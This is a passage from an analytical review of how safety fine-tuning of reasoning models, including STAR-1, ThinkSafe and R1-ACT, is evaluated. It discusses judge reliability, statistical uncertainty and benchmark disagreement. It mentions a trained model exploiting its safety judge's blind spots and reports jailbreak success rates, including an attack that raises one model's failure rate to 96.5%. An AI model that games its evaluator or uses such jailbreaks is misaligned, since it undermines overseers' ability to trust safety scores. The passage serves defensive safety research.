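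Always taking the most probable next token, as Wang and colleagues did, makes the test repeatable, but chat services usually add some randomness, and users can ask again. If a model responds unsafely to a prompt with probability *q* each time, the probability of at least one unsafe response in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

Two hypothetical models could both score about 95% on a safety test that samples one response per prompt, yet differ when each prompt is tried repeatedly. If the first model always fails on the same 5% of prompts and never on the rest, ten attempts at each prompt still produce unsafe responses to only 5% of them. If the second has a 5% chance of failing on any attempt at any prompt, ten attempts produce at least one unsafe response to about 40% of prompts. Pathmanathan and Huang found that many of their models' failures depended on chance, so real models may be partly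 like the second one.

Using the same judge to filter the training data raises a different concern, since the trained model could learn to exploit the judge's blind spots. Lee and colleagues used Llama-Guard in both roles for ThinkSafe, then repeated the training with WildGuard as the filter. With Llama-Guard still judging, Qwen3-8B's harmful-response rate changed from 9.1% to 9.6% on HarmBench and from 7.4% to 7.1% on WildJailbreak. Using the same model in both roles had evidently not inflated ThinkSafe's results much.

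Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, used a more thorough evaluation. They ran their judge model nine times on each response, took the majority verdict, and counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning trace or the final answer was unsafe. Voting makes the verdicts more consistent, but it cannot correct a mistake the judge makes repeatedly.

### How certain the scores are

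STAR-1's 8B and 14B models both scored 92.8% on WildJailbreak, which is 232 safe responses out of 250. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

$$0.928 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.928 \times 0.072}{250}} = 0.928 \pm 0.032$$

so the model's safety rate on prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 90% to 96%. The 32B model's score of 93.6% is only two prompts better, which is no evidence that it is safer.

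The formula breaks down for perfect scores, where it gives an interval of zero width. The 8B model gave no unsafe responses to the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. To see how high its true failure rate *q* could be, one can ask which rate would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q)^{313} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx 0.0095$$

A model with a perfect score could therefore still give an unsafe response to about one request in 105. That is an excellent result for a research model, but at that rate a service that receives millions of harmful requests would still produce many unsafe responses.

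The average over all four tests is more certain, at about 1.3 points either way for the 8B model. Using more prompts would also reduce the uncertainty. Judging by the percentages they report for WildJailbreak, Lee and colleagues used about 2,000 prompts, which gives an uncertainty of about 2 points for Qwen3-8B after STAR-1 training, compared with nearly 6 if they had used 250.

These intervals account only for chance in which prompts were sampled. They don't measure how a model would do on prompts from another source, where the differences can be much larger.

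### Safe on three tests and harmful on a fourth

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, s1.1-7B had the same average safety rate after training on STAR-1 and on R1-ACT, but its results on BeaverTails were very different. The table adds the scores after training on versions of the datasets that the model had rewritten in its own words:

| Training data | Safe, average of three tests: original / rewritten | Harmful on BeaverTails: original / rewritten |
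|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 99.5 / 96.3 | 1.2 / 1.9 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4 / 98.1 | 17.1 / 4.8 |
| R1-ACT | 98.4 / 98.4 | 40.0 / 39.9 |

With 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, chance would shift the result by only two or three points either way. Xie and colleagues do not explain the disagreement, and several causes are plausible.

Xie's group used Llama-Guard to judge the first three tests and checked its verdicts by hand, because it sometimes labels safe responses as unsafe. For BeaverTails, they used beaver-dam-7b, the judge model that comes with the dataset, and they don't mention checking its verdicts by hand. Any false alarms would therefore count against a model on BeaverTails but not on the other tests.

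The BeaverTails questions may also be less clear-cut. The Qwen chat model that s1.1-7B descends from gave harmful responses to 18.6% of them, although it responded safely to 94.6% of StrongREJECT's prompts. The rate after training on STAR-1 was similar, at 17.1%, so the training may only have brought the model back to the level of an ordinary chat model. STAR-1 also leaves out requests that reasonable people disagree about, so it would not teach a model to refuse them.

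But the rate fell from 17.1% to 4.8% after training on the rewritten STAR-1 data, even though the questions and the judge stayed the same. So the wording of the training responses must also matter, unless the two training runs differed by chance. STAR-1's responses sometimes offer partial help, which beaver-dam-7b may label as harmful, and the rewriting may have replaced some of this help with plain refusals. Reading the two models' responses to the questions where they differ would show whether this happened.

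A model's general willingness to answer also explains some of the pattern. Across the untrained s1.1-7B and the six versions trained on original data, the share of harmless XSTest questions answered correlates with the harmful-response rate on BeaverTails at about 0.86. R1-ACT does not fit this perfectly, because after training on ten of its examples, the model answered fewer harmless questions than after training on the full STAR-1 set but gave more harmful responses on BeaverTails.

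R1-ACT's 40% may have a separate cause. Its harmful examples contain a trace but no answer, so the trained model may respond to harmful questions with only a trace. If beaver-dam-7b handles missing answers badly, it could label these responses harmful whatever the trace contains, which would explain why rewriting the traces did not change the rate. It is equally possible that the trained model classifies many BeaverTails questions as harmless and answers them.

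Swapping the judges would distinguish between these explanations without more training. Llama-Guard could label the existing BeaverTails responses, and beaver-dam-7b could label the responses to the other three tests. The gap would disappear if the choice of judge caused it and remain if the questions did.

### More failures on HarmBench

HarmBench also gives a less favourable picture than StrongREJECT, even with the same judge. Lee and colleagues report these harmful-response rates, in percent, for models they trained with LoRA:

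| Model | StrongREJECT, after STAR-1 | HarmBench, before → after STAR-1 | HarmBench, after ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 1.5B | 77.0 | 67.3 → 62.8 | 53.0 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 47.9 | 57.0 → 53.0 | 40.2 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 3.5 | 52.3 → 21.3 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | 38.2 → 33.7 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.3 | 35.1 → 24.4 | 9.1 |

The first two rows provide little evidence about STAR-1, because after such light training both models still responded harmfully to about half or more of StrongREJECT's plain requests too. The 8B distillation is more informative because it refused nearly all of StrongREJECT's requests after training, yet still responded harmfully to more than a fifth of HarmBench's. For Qwen3-8B, the harmful-response rate was 19 times as high on HarmBench as on StrongREJECT.

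Some of this may come from HarmBench's copyright requests, which DeepSeek blamed for R1's low score. The versions of the test may also differ. The percentages in the table fit a total of 602 prompts, about twice the 300 that Wang's group collected, so this version probably contains added or altered requests.

The test and the judge cannot fully explain the 24.4% figure for Qwen3-8B after STAR-1, because ThinkSafe brought the same model down to 9.1% under the same conditions. At least 15 points were therefore avoidable. ThinkSafe had far more training prompts, so its better result does not show that STAR-1's examples were badly chosen.

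Models trained on STAR-1 did much worse on BeaverTails and HarmBench than on StrongREJECT, even though the first two had contributed prompts to STAR-1's training pool. Differences in the requests and in the judging evidently outweighed any benefit from this overlap.

### When attackers can choose their method

Most safety tests average over prompts, but an attacker only needs one method that works. Li and colleagues take this into account in their comparison of 32 open models from 13 families, with between 3 and 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of prompts, which together included 56 jailbreak techniques, and ran most of the models both without further attacks and with four additional ones. If $A(m,d,a)$ is the share of prompts in set *d* that draw an unsafe response from model *m* under condition *a*, the model's overall score is

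$$A(m) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\max_a A(m,d,a)$$

Suppose a model's rates on one set of prompts are 2%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 84% under the five conditions. The average is 20%, but the formula gives a vulnerability score of 84% because an attacker can use whichever method works best. Scores calculated this way are therefore much worse than ordinary harmful-response rates.

One type of attack, which exploits a feature that some commercial services offer, multiplied success rates by 3.4 on average and raised the rate for one 36-billion-parameter model from 0.6% to 96.5%. A closely related type raised success rates by only 3 to 5 percentage points. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on ordinary prompts and still have almost no resistance to a particular attack.

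None of the 13 families was trained on STAR-1, so the comparison does not measure how well a small safety dataset holds up. Zhou and colleagues provide some direct evidence. An attack of the more successful type still worked 24.0% of the time on their 8B distilled model trained on STAR-1 and its harmless examples, compared with 0.6% for plain StrongREJECT requests.

Li and colleagues found that DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than the models they were derived from, and conclude that distillation and other later training can weaken safety. Most of the distilled models had little safety training to begin with, so its absence may explain part of the difference. They recommend making safety an explicit goal during distillation, alongside ability. STAR-1 instead repairs the model afterwards, which takes less compute, but the comparison does not test which approach works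 better.

The three safest models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Qwen3-Next, all write reasoning traces, so reasoning itself does not seem to be the problem. Newer models were not always safer, since several from 2025 did worse than a Llama model released in July 2024. The results suggest that training data and methods matter more than size, though comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect of any one choice.

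### The limits of a mathematical guarantee

Lee and colleagues derive a bound on how often a trained model can fail, which makes the problem of carrying over to new attacks more precise. For a prompt *x*, let δ(*x*) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the safe target responses to the trained model's responses, so that it is small when the model imitates the targets well. If α(*x*) is the probability that the trained model's response passes the safety filter, then δ(*x*) is at least −log α(*x*), and therefore

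$$P(\text{filter rejects the response to } x) = 1-\alpha(x) \le 1 - e^{-\delta(x)}$$

The filter rejects at most 4.9% of responses if δ is 0.05, and at most about 50% if δ is 0.7. The result applies to any set of safe target responses, including those written by a teacher model, so it covers STAR-1's approach as well as ThinkSafe's.

The bound relies on the filter to define safety, so a harmful response that the filter accepts doesn't count as a failure. It also needs δ to be small for the prompt in question. Fine-tuning reduces the divergence on the training prompts, and perhaps on similar ones, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that it stays small for an unfamiliar jailbreak. That has to be tested, and the results apply only to the kinds of prompt tested.

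### Conversations, languages, tools and further training

Wang and colleagues tested a narrow range of uses. They took only single-turn English conversations from WildChat, so their result closest to ordinary use leaves out follow-up questions and other languages. Lee and colleagues also evaluated only single-turn prompts. They leave multi-turn jailbreaks, attacks hidden in long documents and tool use to future work.

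Jailbreaks spread over several turns appear to be a real weakness. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning on STAR-1 and its harmless examples did not reduce their success. The STAR-1 preprint reports no results for other languages, where a model might recognise harmful requests less reliably or fail to apply a habit it learned in English. The R1 distillations accept only text, but harmful requests in images would matter for anyone who adapted the method to a model that accepts pictures.

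Lee and colleagues tested only whether models refuse harmful requests. Safe tool use also requires preventing an AI agent from taking unauthorised actions that no one requested, which is a different task.

Further fine-tuning is perhaps the most important missing test for freely downloadable models, because users often adapt them to their own purposes. About a thousand worked solutions undid much of the safety training of the chat model behind s1.1-32B, and the STAR-1 preprint does not test whether the same would happen to a model trained on STAR-1. Anyone could check by training the published STAR-1 models on a thousand mathematics problems and repeating the safety tests. For the 8B model, this would probably take about as little computing time as training on STAR-1 did, though longer solutions would add to it.
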